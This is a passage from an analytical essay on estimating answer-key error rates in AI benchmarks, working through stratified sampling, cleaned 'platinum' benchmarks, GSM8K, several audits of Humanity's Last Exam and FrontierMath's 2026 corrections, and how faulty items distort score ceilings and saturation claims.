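The second row comes from *MMGist*, for which Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) checked the faults by hand. In the third row, 22 items had a wrong key and five were subjective. The share of universally failed items that are faulty depends on how many sound items are too hard for every model. Most of the response pairs in the third row are easy to judge, so almost nothing except a bad label could make 108 models fail. Many image puzzles, by contrast, are too hard for current models. On a benchmark of very difficult expert questions, universal failure would be fairly weak evidence of a fault.

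### From a list of suspects to an error rate

A precision of 84% or 95% describes only the items at the top of a ranked list. An auditor who finds that 42 of the 50 top-ranked items are faulty can't tell from this whether the benchmark has 50 faulty items or 500.

To get an error rate, the auditor can check a random sample of the unflagged items, as Northcutt's team did for ImageNet, along with a random sample of the flagged ones. Statisticians call the two groups strata. If w is the flagged share of the benchmark, and e_F and e_U are the error rates in the two groups, the overall error rate is

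e = w·e_F + (1 − w)·e_U

With 5% of items flagged, and using Land and Bikel's rates of 81% and 3%, this gives

e = 0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0405 + 0.0285 = 6.9%

About two fifths of the faulty items (2.85 of the 6.9 percentage points) are among those that the search did not flag. Only 3% of the unflagged items are faulty, compared with 81% of the flagged ones, but there are nineteen times as many unflagged items.

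The smaller rate is also more sensitive to reviewers' mistakes. If GPT-5.4 wrongly faulted 2% of sound items, only about 1% of the unflagged items would really be faulty, and the total would fall from 6.9% to 5.0%. The unflagged items need a human check before anyone relies on the 6.9% figure.

An auditor who wants to estimate a benchmark's error rate should spend most reviews on unflagged items. With the rates above and 500 reviews, the most precise estimate comes from checking about 54 flagged items and 446 unflagged ones. This gives a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, which a simple random sample would need about 970 reviews to match. Reviewing 500 flagged items would let the auditor correct far more of the benchmark, but the error rate among unflagged items would remain unknown.

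Inaccurate flags make the estimate less precise, but it remains valid because the auditor samples at random within each group and weights the groups by size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator to measure how often a model is right, grouping its answers by the model's stated confidence.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI to label product listings, shows how much errors among unflagged items can change an accuracy estimate. A panel of models flagged 11.1% of the labels, and about 66.8% of those were wrong. If all the unflagged labels were right, accuracy would be 92.6%. Experts then checked 400 unflagged labels and found no errors in the 100 that every model had rated correct, but 12 in the 300 on which the panel was divided. This lowered the estimate to 90.5%. Because the unanimous sample had only 100 labels, the true accuracy could be another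 point or so lower.

Auditors can also choose the next item to review as they go. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses predictions of which labels are wrong to direct expert review, and its intervals remain valid no matter when the auditor stops. In its experiments, this method usually needed far fewer reviews than others with the same guarantee.

### Cleaning fifteen old benchmarks

Removing the faulty items and retesting the models is a direct way to tell saturation from a capability limit, because any remaining errors are on sound questions.

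Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks, 3,662 questions in all, and called the results "platinum benchmarks". They gave each question to several leading models of early 2025 and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions. One benchmark of questions about photographs had no single answer key, so they relabelled all 600 of its questions and removed 352. From the other fourteen, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected the key for 26 more.

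Their counts can be used to estimate how often models match the key on faulty questions. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 27 of the 300 questions were faulty. The models averaged 10.1 errors on the original questions and 5.2 on the cleaned ones, so about 4.9 errors fell on the faulty questions. The models therefore matched the key on about 22 of the 27, or 82%. The table repeats the calculation for some of the other benchmarks. The ceiling is the score of a model that makes no mistakes on sound questions and matches the key on faulty ones as often as the average model did.

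| Benchmark | Faulty questions | Match rate | Ceiling | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 90 of 250 | 49% | 81.5% | 77.5% |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 72 of 250 | 67% | 90.4% | 89.4% |
| TabFact (tables) | 30 of 200 | 57% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 30 of 300 | 52% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 27 of 300 | 82% | 98.4% | 96.6% |
| Winograd WSC (pronouns) | 5 of 200 | 68% | 99.2% | 91.7% |

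On HotpotQA, the average model scored only a point below the ceiling, so the faulty questions explain nearly all of the points it lost. On the Winograd questions, it scored more than seven points below the ceiling because the models were misinterpreting pronouns. GSM8K is in between. Its error rate is 9%, but the faulty questions lowered the average model's score by less than two points, because most of the models' answers matched the key on most of those questions.

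(The paper's introduction gives GSM8K's error rate as 5%, and so does Stanford AI Lab's summary of the later work by Truong's team. The counts behind these statements are 27 in 300 and 88 in 997, or about 9% in both cases.)

The high match rate helps explain why Land and Bikel's method flagged only five of 1,296 questions from GSM8K. The method flags items that strong models miss, but strong models match the key on most of GSM8K's faulty questions. The multiple-choice format probably also lowered the count, since a model can't choose the answer to a rival reading of a question if that answer isn't among the options.

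Cleaning GSM8K also changed the ranking of models. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was third from the bottom before the revision and second from the top after it. Its move away from the bottom is probably meaningful, but its exact rank near the top is much less so, because it made one error on the 274 cleaned questions and 11 of the 24 models made three or fewer.

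Some low scores on GSM8K come from grading faults like the "$4.00" example. In the version that Truong's team studied, the grader takes the last number in a response as the answer, even if that number only restates part of the question. The team checked the first 100 questions by hand and found about 30 faulty, 28 of them because of grading. With a better grader, the error rate would be about 2%, so a benchmark's error rate depends on its grader as well as its questions and answer key. That 2% is far below the 9% from the platinum labels, so the reviewers may also have disagreed about what counts as ambiguous.

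### Mistakes on simple, sound questions

None of the 24 models got every cleaned question right. The best, OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort setting, missed 23 of the 3,000. One question said that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

Vendrow and colleagues found two error patterns that they could reproduce with new questions. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up an answer that was already a whole number. It correctly calculated that 4,422 students need 737 six-seat buses, then added one because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". It made this error on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Before the cleaning, people could easily have attributed such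 errors to noise in the benchmark.

The nearest recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a different set of simple questions. It has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants, and more than half include images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed all the models' wrong answers and flagged only 3% of them as possibly right, which is about 0.3% of all answers. If that is accurate, the highest achievable score is close to 99.7%, and nearly all of the two to four points the best models lost were real mistakes.

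Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. For example, when asked how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, several models answered incorrectly. The models are also inconsistent. On average, the top five answered all four variants correctly, on all four tries at each, in only 86% of the groups. These scores aren't directly comparable with those on the platinum benchmarks because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed.

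That rule is a failure screen, and like other such screens it selected many flawed items. Most human testers could solve the first prompt in 251 groups, but an audit removed 115 of these groups (46%) for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Without the audit, the models would have appeared to fail many more simple questions than they do.

### Faults that no model exposes

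Inspecting only the questions that models get wrong saves a great deal of work, but it misses any faulty question on which every model's answer matches the key. Vendrow and colleagues therefore note that their count of faults is a lower bound. Truong and colleagues later found 16 more faulty questions in GSM8K, though some of these may be grading faults, which the earlier study did not count.

Reviewers also introduce errors. The cleaned high-school mathematics questions share 100 items with MMLU-Redux, and the two sets of labels agree on 99. For the remaining item, according to Vendrow's team, an MMLU-Redux expert had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

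The missed faults affect the error rate more than the ceiling. If every model matches the key on a faulty question, the question raises e but doesn't lower any model's score. The ceilings in the table above therefore still hold for the models of early 2025, even if many such questions remain.

A benchmark cleaned by inspecting only the questions that a panel of models missed may still contain wrong answers that penalize later models. One GSM8K question says that a $20,000 car "depreciates at a constant rate of 21% per year" and asks for its price after three years. The answer key subtracts 21% of the original price each year and gets $7,400. Compounding the loss, which is how people normally understand such a rate, gives about $9,861. If every model in the panel had subtracted as the key does, nobody would have inspected the question, and the first model to compound would be marked wrong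 for giving the better answer.

Checking a random sample of the questions that no model missed would show how often those questions are faulty. Suppose a benchmark has 300 questions, every model passes 240 of them, and reviewers find that 27 of the other 60 are faulty. If a reviewer then checks 100 of the 240 and finds three faulty, about seven of the 240 are probably faulty, and the estimated error rate rises from 9% to 11.4%. The check would take a day or two for school mathematics. For graduate-level science, it would cost about as much per question as the original expert validation.

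## Humanity's Last Exam: several audits and several error rates

Several teams have had experts check Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. Their estimates of its error rate range from about 15% to 29%, and one audit left so many questions undecided that the true rate could be above 50%. The estimates differ largely because the teams checked different questions and counted different things as faults.

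### How the organisers collected and reviewed the questions

Nearly 1,000 people wrote questions for HLE, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a short exact answer. Mathematics makes up 41% of the set, biology and medicine 11%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%.

The organisers first tested each question on several leading language models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question could also pass if the models did worse on average than random guessing. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. The reviewers and organisers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, then published 2,500 and kept a private set to detect models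 that had been tuned to the public one.

Contributors had good reasons to keep trying. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. These rewards attracted qualified people, but a contributor who made a mistake in the answer key would see only that the models had failed, which was the goal.

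The human reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant fields. Each question received one to three reviews aimed at improving it, and organisers and trained reviewers then chose which questions to include. However, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. An HLE reviewer could therefore approve a question without solving it, whereas GPQA's validators had to answer each question themselves. The organisers knew this was a weakness, and after the release they ran a bug bounty that invited the public to report errors.

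### How the model filter concentrates faults

Let e₀ be the share of submitted questions that are faulty. Let f be the chance that the models fail a faulty question, and s the chance that they fail a sound one. The faulty share of the questions that pass the filter is

e = e₀·f / [e₀·f + (1 − e₀)·s]

Suppose that 5% of submissions are faulty, and that models fail 90% of the faulty questions and 15% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, keeping only the questions that models fail would leave 45 of the 50 faulty ones and about 142 of the 950 sound ones. The faulty share would rise from 5% to 24%.

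It's easier to see what drives this in terms of odds. Before the filter, the odds that a question is faulty are 1 to 19. The filter multiplies them by f/s, which is 6 here, so they become 6 to 19. The multiplier grows as s falls, which means that a filter built from stronger models does more damage:

| Share of sound questions that models fail | Odds multiplier | Faulty share after the filter |
|---|---|---|
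| 50% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 15% | 6 | 24% |
| 5% | 18 | 49% |

With these made-up numbers, 18.75% of submissions pass the filter. The real proportion was about 13,000 in 70,000, or 18.6%. The match is coincidental and doesn't confirm the made-up numbers, because many other combinations give the same pass rate. If 1% of submissions were faulty and models failed 18% of the sound ones, nearly the same number would pass, but fewer than 5% of those that passed would be faulty. The 70,000 attempts also include repeated tries at the same question.

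Human review can undo some of this concentration of faulty questions. To cut the faulty share from 24% to 15%, reviewers would have to accept faulty questions a little over half as often as sound ones. That seems achievable even with five minutes per question, since some faults are obvious. The faulty share would still be three times as high as among the submissions.

### Four audits

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, tried its agent on HLE's biology and chemistry questions and noticed that some of the benchmark's answers looked wrong. In July 2025 it published an audit of the text-only questions in those subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the audit combined human review with AI-backed analysis and judged the answers against published research. FutureHouse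 estimated that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers conflict with the literature. The 3.7-point margin matches one standard error for a random sample of about 150 questions, which would give a 95% interval of about 23% to 37%. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

Phan and colleagues had already audited their own benchmark before its release. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 sampled questions in full. Auditors, question writers and organisers then discussed suspected errors until they agreed. The organisers looked for other questions with similar problems, removed or revised them, and audited a new sample of 200. This gave an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set, with a sampling range of roughly 11% to 21%. After FutureHouse's audit, Phan and colleagues also had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health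 questions, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) audited physics questions from HLE for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of how well AI systems can spot mistakes in other models' reasoning, because they needed questions with trustworthy answers. They started with 228 HLE questions in physics and neighbouring fields and kept the text-only ones that required an exact answer and didn't test factual recall. Among the 99 that remained, they found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

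The broadest audit is *HLE-Verified*, in which a team at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by internal experts. The current version certifies 668 questions unchanged, revises 1,143 and marks 689 as uncertain. (In the first version, from February 2026, the numbers were 641, 1,170 and 689.) About 27% of HLE therefore passed without a change, but this doesn't show that the rest is faulty.

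### What Alibaba's team actually revised

Every HLE question comes with an explanation of its answer. The explanation helps reviewers, but the grader compares a model's response only with the reference answer, so an explanation that skips a step doesn't affect any score if the answer is right.

The first version of *HLE-Verified* revised 1,170 of the 2,500 questions, or 47%. It changed the question or the reference answer in 624 of these and only the explanation in the other 546. The 624 make up 25% of all questions, which is a more useful starting point for an upper bound on the error rate than 47%.

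Even some of the 624 may not affect scores. In computer science, 92% of the defects in question wording were problems with notation, formatting or terminology, and a strong model can often infer what the writer meant. Most defects in the reference answers are more serious, since about 90% of them were plainly incorrect answers (97% in biology and medicine). For example, one reference answer gave the reticular formation, a network running through the brainstem, as the source of a complete palsy of the nerve that moves the eye. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains that nerve's nucleus.

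Some corrections are easier to dispute. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. One question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because the hardware performs the two calculations differently and rounding makes the results diverge. Alibaba's team changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who had measured the rate could reasonably prefer the original. I would have called this item ambiguous, but the team recorded it as a wrong answer.

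The 689 uncertain questions are harder to interpret. Alibaba's team admitted a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, reasoning that a faulty question distorts scores while a missing one only shrinks the benchmark. They also focused their repairs on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually establish what is correct. A question could therefore be labelled uncertain because the available reviewers lacked the expertise to judge it.

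The error rate is 25% if all the uncertain questions are sound, 34% if they are faulty as often as the 1,811 questions the team resolved, and 53% if they are all faulty.

The physics questions provide a partial check on the highest figure. Alibaba's team could confirm that the wording was valid for only about a third of the physics questions it had not certified in its initial review, and it was uncertain about most of the rest. Yeadon's group, which included physicists, reached a verdict on most of the questions it examined and found a majority of them sound. Many of the physics questions that Alibaba's team was uncertain about are probably sound too, although the two groups examined different selections.

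### How the definition of a fault changes the physics result

The figure of 16 in 99 covers only wrong reference answers. While labelling solutions to 90 of the 99 questions, Yeadon and colleagues dropped another 11. Some were physically inconsistent. Three described imaginary universes whose rules were too loose to determine an answer. Others had more than one defensible answer, including a question about metal fatigue whose answer depends on the assumed maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard.

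Of the 16 questions with wrong answers, 14 stayed in the study with corrected keys. The other two may be among the 11 that the group dropped, so 25 to 27 questions were faulty in total. That is an error rate of 25% to 27%, compared with 16% for key errors alone. This broader rate for physics is close to FutureHouse's 29% for biology and chemistry.

The time spent on each question probably matters as well. Yeadon's group had already read the questions to select the 99, but removed those 11 only during labelling, when annotators worked through three solutions to each question step by step. A reviewer with five minutes would probably have missed the problems in several of them.

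The error rate also depends on the subject, though perhaps less than the gap between 15.4% and 29% suggests. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up only 18% of HLE. If 29% of those questions and 12% of the others were faulty, the overall rate would be about 15%, so the two figures can both be right. But *HLE-Verified* gives little reason to think that biology questions are unusually bad. In both mathematics and biology, 35% to 40% of the questions that were not certified in the initial review had an invalid answer.

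### The benchmark authors' reply

Phan and colleagues accept that HLE contains errors but argue that outside audits can easily overstate them. They note that experts often disagree about items in well-known benchmarks, and that disagreement tends to be higher in health and medicine, even among qualified physicians.

They mainly argue that one expert is not enough to review a question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer key and that the others had overlooked. If one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, the disagreement rate on the biology, chemistry and health questions would have risen from 18% to 25%. They note that 25% is close to FutureHouse's result.

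They also defend the kind of knowledge that HLE tests. Contributors drew some questions from their own experiments so that models couldn't find the answers online. An outside reviewer may be unable to confirm such an answer from the literature, even if it is right. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, and a reviewer who looks beyond those options for the best possible answer may reject an official answer that is the best one listed.

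The point about multiple-choice questions seems right, but it can explain only part of the disagreement, because three quarters of HLE's questions have no options. The argument from unpublished experience is weaker against FutureHouse than it seems, because FutureHouse counted answers that conflict with published research, which is a stronger objection than a lack of published support. A contributor's experiment might be right and the literature wrong, but then a model that gives the best-supported answer is marked wrong. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the benchmark's stated aim that every answer should be unambiguous and easy to verify.

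The case for several reviewers is the strongest part of the reply, but a majority can also be wrong. One reviewer may know that the key is wrong from an obscure paper the others haven't read, and they would then outvote the only person with the relevant evidence. Discussion between reviewers helps whether the majority is right or wrong, but simply counting votes may not.

### One dissenter or a majority

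The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts can greatly change a reported error rate, even if the questions and reviewers stay the same. Suppose 15% of a benchmark's questions are faulty and three reviewers make independent mistakes. Each flags 80% of the faulty questions and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| Rule for flagging a question | Faulty questions flagged | Sound questions flagged | Reported rate |
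|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three objects | 99% | 27% | 38% |
| A single reviewer objects | 80% | 10% | 20.5% |
| At least two of three object | 90% | 3% | 16% |
| All three object | 51% | 0.1% | 8% |

The majority rule comes closest to the true 15% here. It would do worse if most of the faults were visible only to a rare specialist.

In HLE's own review, the change from 18% to 25% was much smaller than the change from 16% to 38% in the table. If three reviewers read each question independently and the final 18% was correct, then 82% of the questions were sound, and at least one reviewer objected to sound questions that made up 7% of the total. Each reviewer would then have objected to only about 3% of the sound questions.

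A single reviewer that careful would report about 19% or 20%. The 25% figure counts a question if any of several reviewers objected, which gives more chances for a false alarm than using one reviewer per question. So if FutureHouse used one reviewer per question, the choice of rule explains less of its 29% than its closeness to 25% suggests. Its reviewers may have been stricter, or the literature may have given them more grounds to object. Chance could also account for several percentage points.

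### Correcting an audit for its reviewers' mistakes

The earlier correction for reviewer error can show how strict FutureHouse's reviewers would have to be. With f now standing for the share of questions that the reviewers fault, it is

e = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator is the flag rate minus 1 − Sp, the rate that the same reviewers would produce on a flawless benchmark.

Suppose FutureHouse's process caught 90% of the faulty questions. If its specificity was 97%, like that of the hypothetical HLE reviewers above, the corrected error rate is (0.29 − 0.03) / 0.87, or about 30%. If its specificity was 85%, the corrected rate is (0.29 − 0.15) / 0.75, or about 19%, almost the same as the benchmark authors' 18%.

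The disagreement between the two teams could therefore depend on whether FutureHouse's reviewers wrongly faulted 3% or 15% of the sound questions. Either rate seems possible. Biology papers often report conflicting results, and an AI agent that searches for contrary evidence will sometimes find it even when the answer is correct. The correction also increases the uncertainty. If the 3.7 points are one standard error, it grows to about 4.3 points at the 3% rate and 4.9 at the 15% rate.

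A researcher could narrow this down without a new audit by checking how often FutureHouse left out biology and chemistry questions that Alibaba's team had certified unchanged, since both teams released their vetted questions. New specialists could then judge the questions on which the two teams differ.

### How corrections moved the scores

Alibaba's team tested seven leading models of early 2026 on the original and revised versions of the questions without images. Scores on the full set were about 7 to 10 percentage points higher with the revised versions. On the questions whose wording or reference answer had changed, scores were about 30 to 40 points higher.

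These two results fit together. There were 572 changed questions among about 2,158 text-only ones, or 26.5%. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the changed questions, which should raise its overall score by 7.9 points. Its reported gain was 7.8. The same arithmetic gives each model's score on all the other questions, which is the last column here:

| Model | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | All other questions |
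|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 43% | 24% |

After correction, the changed questions were easier than the rest of HLE for most of these models, and much easier for the weaker ones. The model filter would produce this pattern, because it kept out sound questions that the models found easy but could let in a question with a wrong key even if the models knew the right answer.

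A less flattering explanation is that the experts who made the final decisions may have leaned toward the answers of AI models, which Alibaba's team used to find suspect questions and propose repairs. The new keys would then favour models in general, including on questions where the models share a mistake. The scores alone can't separate the two explanations, but specialists could test this one by solving a sample of the repaired questions without seeing either key.

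The corrections hardly changed the order of the models on the leaderboard, but they did change how overconfident the models appeared. Early results on HLE suggested that models were badly overconfident, since they often stated high confidence in answers that were scored as wrong. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions and from 45 to 36 over the full set. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that had been scored as wrong because of errors in the key.

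### Where the best models stand

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9% on the original text-only questions. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% when HLE came out.

The best models in Alibaba's test matched the original key on about 20% of the changed questions. If the same match rate applies to newer models and to all faulty questions, the audits imply these ceilings:

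| Basis of the estimate | Error rate | Ceiling | Accuracy on sound questions at a score of 55.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark authors' audit | 15.4% | 88% | 62% |
| *HLE-Verified*, changed questions only | 25% | 80% | 67% |
| *HLE-Verified*, uncertain ones faulty at the same rate | 34% | 73% | 74% |
| *HLE-Verified*, all uncertain ones faulty | 53% | 58% | 95% |

The 20% match rate may be too low, because the team used models' failures to help find faulty questions and would more easily have missed faulty questions where the models' answers matched the key. A higher match rate would raise all four ceilings and lower the accuracy figures.

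Yeadon's physics questions give a separate rough estimate of how much wrong keys lower scores. After the group removed or corrected the faulty questions, three leading models of spring 2026 answered 65% correctly on average. The original keys were wrong for 14 of the 79 questions. If the models did as well on those 14 as on the others, the wrong keys would have lowered their average score by about 12 points.

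Under the assumptions in the first three rows of the table, the best models of August 2026 still failed at least a quarter of the sound questions, so HLE was not saturated. They were near the ceiling only in the last row, which assumes that every uncertain question is faulty. A model that scored well above 58% on the original questions would be evidence against that assumption, unless it had also become much better at matching faulty answer keys.

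## FrontierMath: an error estimate that rose from 5% to 42%

FrontierMath is a set of a few hundred very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI has used since 2024 to test AI models. Outside teams could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its questions are public, but few people outside Epoch AI and its funder, OpenAI, can see FrontierMath's problems, so the estimates of its error rate come from Epoch AI. They rose from about 5% in 2024 to 42% in June 2026. In between, Epoch AI assumed a 10% error rate when it estimated how many problems were beyond the models of the time. The later audit shows how much that estimate depended on the assumption.

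### Exact answers that models can't guess

More than 60 mathematicians helped to build FrontierMath (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Each problem has an exact answer, such as a large integer or a symbolic expression, which a program can check. Other mathematicians review every problem for correctness and ambiguity, and check that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics.

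The first version of FrontierMath had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI published twelve of them and reports scores on the remaining 290 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 48 in Tier 4. A Tier 4 contributor writes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that every answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. The organisers therefore don't have to check proofs by hand, which would take too long for hundreds of problems.

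If a FrontierMath answer key is wrong, a model has almost no chance of matching it, so the match rate m should be close to zero. On GPQA, a blind guess matches a wrong key a quarter of the time. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem whose statement contained a mistake. Several models correctly solved the problem as written, with the answer 281718171540, and were marked wrong.

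A model can still match a faulty key if it reads an ambiguous statement as the writer did, repeats the writer's mistake or has seen the solution in training. If these cases are rare, the error ceiling is roughly 1 − e. Nearly every problem that a model gets right must then be sound, so if a model scores S, the error rate is at most about 1 − S.

### From one problem in twenty to two in five

Before the 2024 release, Epoch AI had a random subsample of problems reviewed a second time. Besiroglu and colleagues report that about 1 in 20 had errors that needed correcting. They compared this with the error rates of other major benchmarks and promised more expert review and larger rewards for reporting errors.

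By October 2025, Epoch AI was giving its original estimate as 7%, which counted fatal ambiguities and faults in the checking program as well as wrong answer keys. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but that figure depended on how hard people had looked, so it was a poor guide to how many errors remained.

In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, and correcting it gave credit to five model configurations that had answered correctly. The other had a misstated question. Epoch AI ran the corrected version on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two solved it. Each problem is worth about two percentage points on Tier 4, so even isolated faults noticeably affected the scores.

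In a notice dated 11 May 2026 on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review.

Version 2 followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. The rate was 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% in Tier 4, which contains the research-level problems.

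### Why the earlier reviews missed so much

Chance can't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. If the second reviewers had checked only 20 problems and found one faulty, the 95% interval for the error rate would have run from 0.9% to 23.6%, and even the upper limit is far below 42%. A larger sample with the same error rate would have given a lower upper limit.

The reviewers must have missed most of the faults, unless the earlier problems were much better than the later ones or Epoch AI used a much stricter standard in 2026. If 42% of the problems they saw were faulty and they raised no false alarms, their sensitivity was 5/42, or about 12%. Counting only the third of problems that the AI-assisted review flagged as fatally flawed raises this to 15%. These figures are rough because the benchmark grew between the two reviews, but both are far below the 54% estimated for MMLU's experts.

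The version 2 changelog gives counts of corrected and removed problems, but not the kinds of error. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a Substack essay, lists lost signs, answers off by one and sound ideas copied wrongly into the checking code. The essay gives no source for this list, though such errors would fit Epoch AI's description.

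Small slips are particularly hard to catch in this format. Nobody can tell by looking at a 20-digit integer that it should end in 7 instead of 6, whereas a physicist may notice that an answer is a thousand times too large. The reviewer has to repeat the whole calculation, which can take days, or follow the writer's solution line by line and risk accepting the same slip. The long answers that prevent guessing therefore probably also make wrong answer keys harder to notice.

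Errors in published problems can also go uncorrected for months. The misstated problem with the answer 281718171540 is in a public set dated February 2025, but Epoch AI didn't correct it until January 2026.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, argue more generally that human annotators can't reliably catch the implicit assumptions in tasks written by experts. FrontierMath supports the claim that human review is unreliable, but the reason may be that a second reviewer usually doesn't have time to redo the calculation. Mathematicians who do have time can find an error such as a lost sign.

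### The claim that less than 70% was within reach

In October 2025, the best single-run score on Tiers 1 to 3 was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), by Greg Burnham, counts the problems that any model had solved on any run. Lucky guesses are rare, so even one success suggests that models can find the solution and may soon do so reliably.

Burnham ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems 32 times. It solved 85 problems with one run, 114 with four, 130 with sixteen and 134 with all 32. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the previous one, and the share of problems solved seemed likely to level off below 50%. As a check, Burnham drew ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none.

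Adding 95 runs of other models and settings brought the total to 165 problems, or 57%. ChatGPT Agent, the only model with web search, solved 14 problems that no other model did. Burnham allowed 7 percentage points for problems that more runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might solve, and 6 for more runs of everything else, which gave a cap of 70%. Burnham then assumed an error rate of 10%, which was meant to be conservative, leaving 20% of the problems "likely out of reach for current models".

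The arithmetic is correct, but the 10% was far too low to be conservative. Version 2 changed about 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3. If every change fixed a fault that had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, the highest possible score on version 1 was about 57% in those tiers (58% for the whole benchmark). Models had already solved 57% by October 2025.

Some corrections may only have clarified a problem statement that models already understood, without changing how any answer was graded. The table shows how the interpretation depends on how many corrections affected grading, assuming that models never match a faulty answer key and that the changes were spread evenly over public and private problems.

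| Assumption about faults | Faulty problems, of 290 | Ceiling | Sound problems solved at least once | Sound problems never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as assumed in October 2025 | 29 | 90% | 63% | 96 |
| Half of version 2's changes affected grading | 62 | 79% | 72% | 63 |
| Three quarters did | 93 | 68% | 84% | 32 |
| All did | 124 | 57% | 99% | 1 |

If half of the changes affected grading, the share of problems out of the models' reach falls from 20% to about 9%. If about 70% of them did, the share falls to zero, because the faults then account for the whole gap between the 70% cap and a perfect score. In that case, the apparent limit on the models' ability came from problems with the answer keys.

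The extra 100 attempts couldn't have revealed the mistake. With an error rate of 10%, about 29 of the 125 unsolved problems would be faulty, so Burnham's ten would include two or three. If all of version 2's changes affected grading, nearly all ten were faulty, and GPT-5 could have solved them without getting credit. A wrong answer key also makes the success curve flatten as the number of runs grows, much as a very hard problem does.

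Burnham's data put only a loose limit on the error rate. The 165 solved problems were almost certainly sound, but the other 125 could all have been faulty, which would be an error rate of 43%. An auditor could have skipped the solved problems and checked a random sample of the rest. The headline claim still holds up, because problems with wrong answer keys are not within reach either. Only the split of the remaining 30% between faulty and hard problems looks wrong.

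### How many corrections changed the grade

The last row of the table is probably too extreme, because it would be right only if the models of 2025 had together solved almost every sound problem. Burnham sorted the runs into six groups, and 25 of the 165 solved problems were solved in only one group. When a search finds that many things only once, it has usually missed others, as in the example of fish in a lake. There were probably some sound problems that no model solved.

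If Epoch AI's wording is accurate, most of the corrections must still have mattered. It flagged "fatal" errors in a third of the problems, about four fifths of the 42% it later changed, and described the whole 42% as critical. *The Epoch Brief* also reports that scores were higher across the board on version 2, as we would expect if the old answer keys had rejected correct answers.

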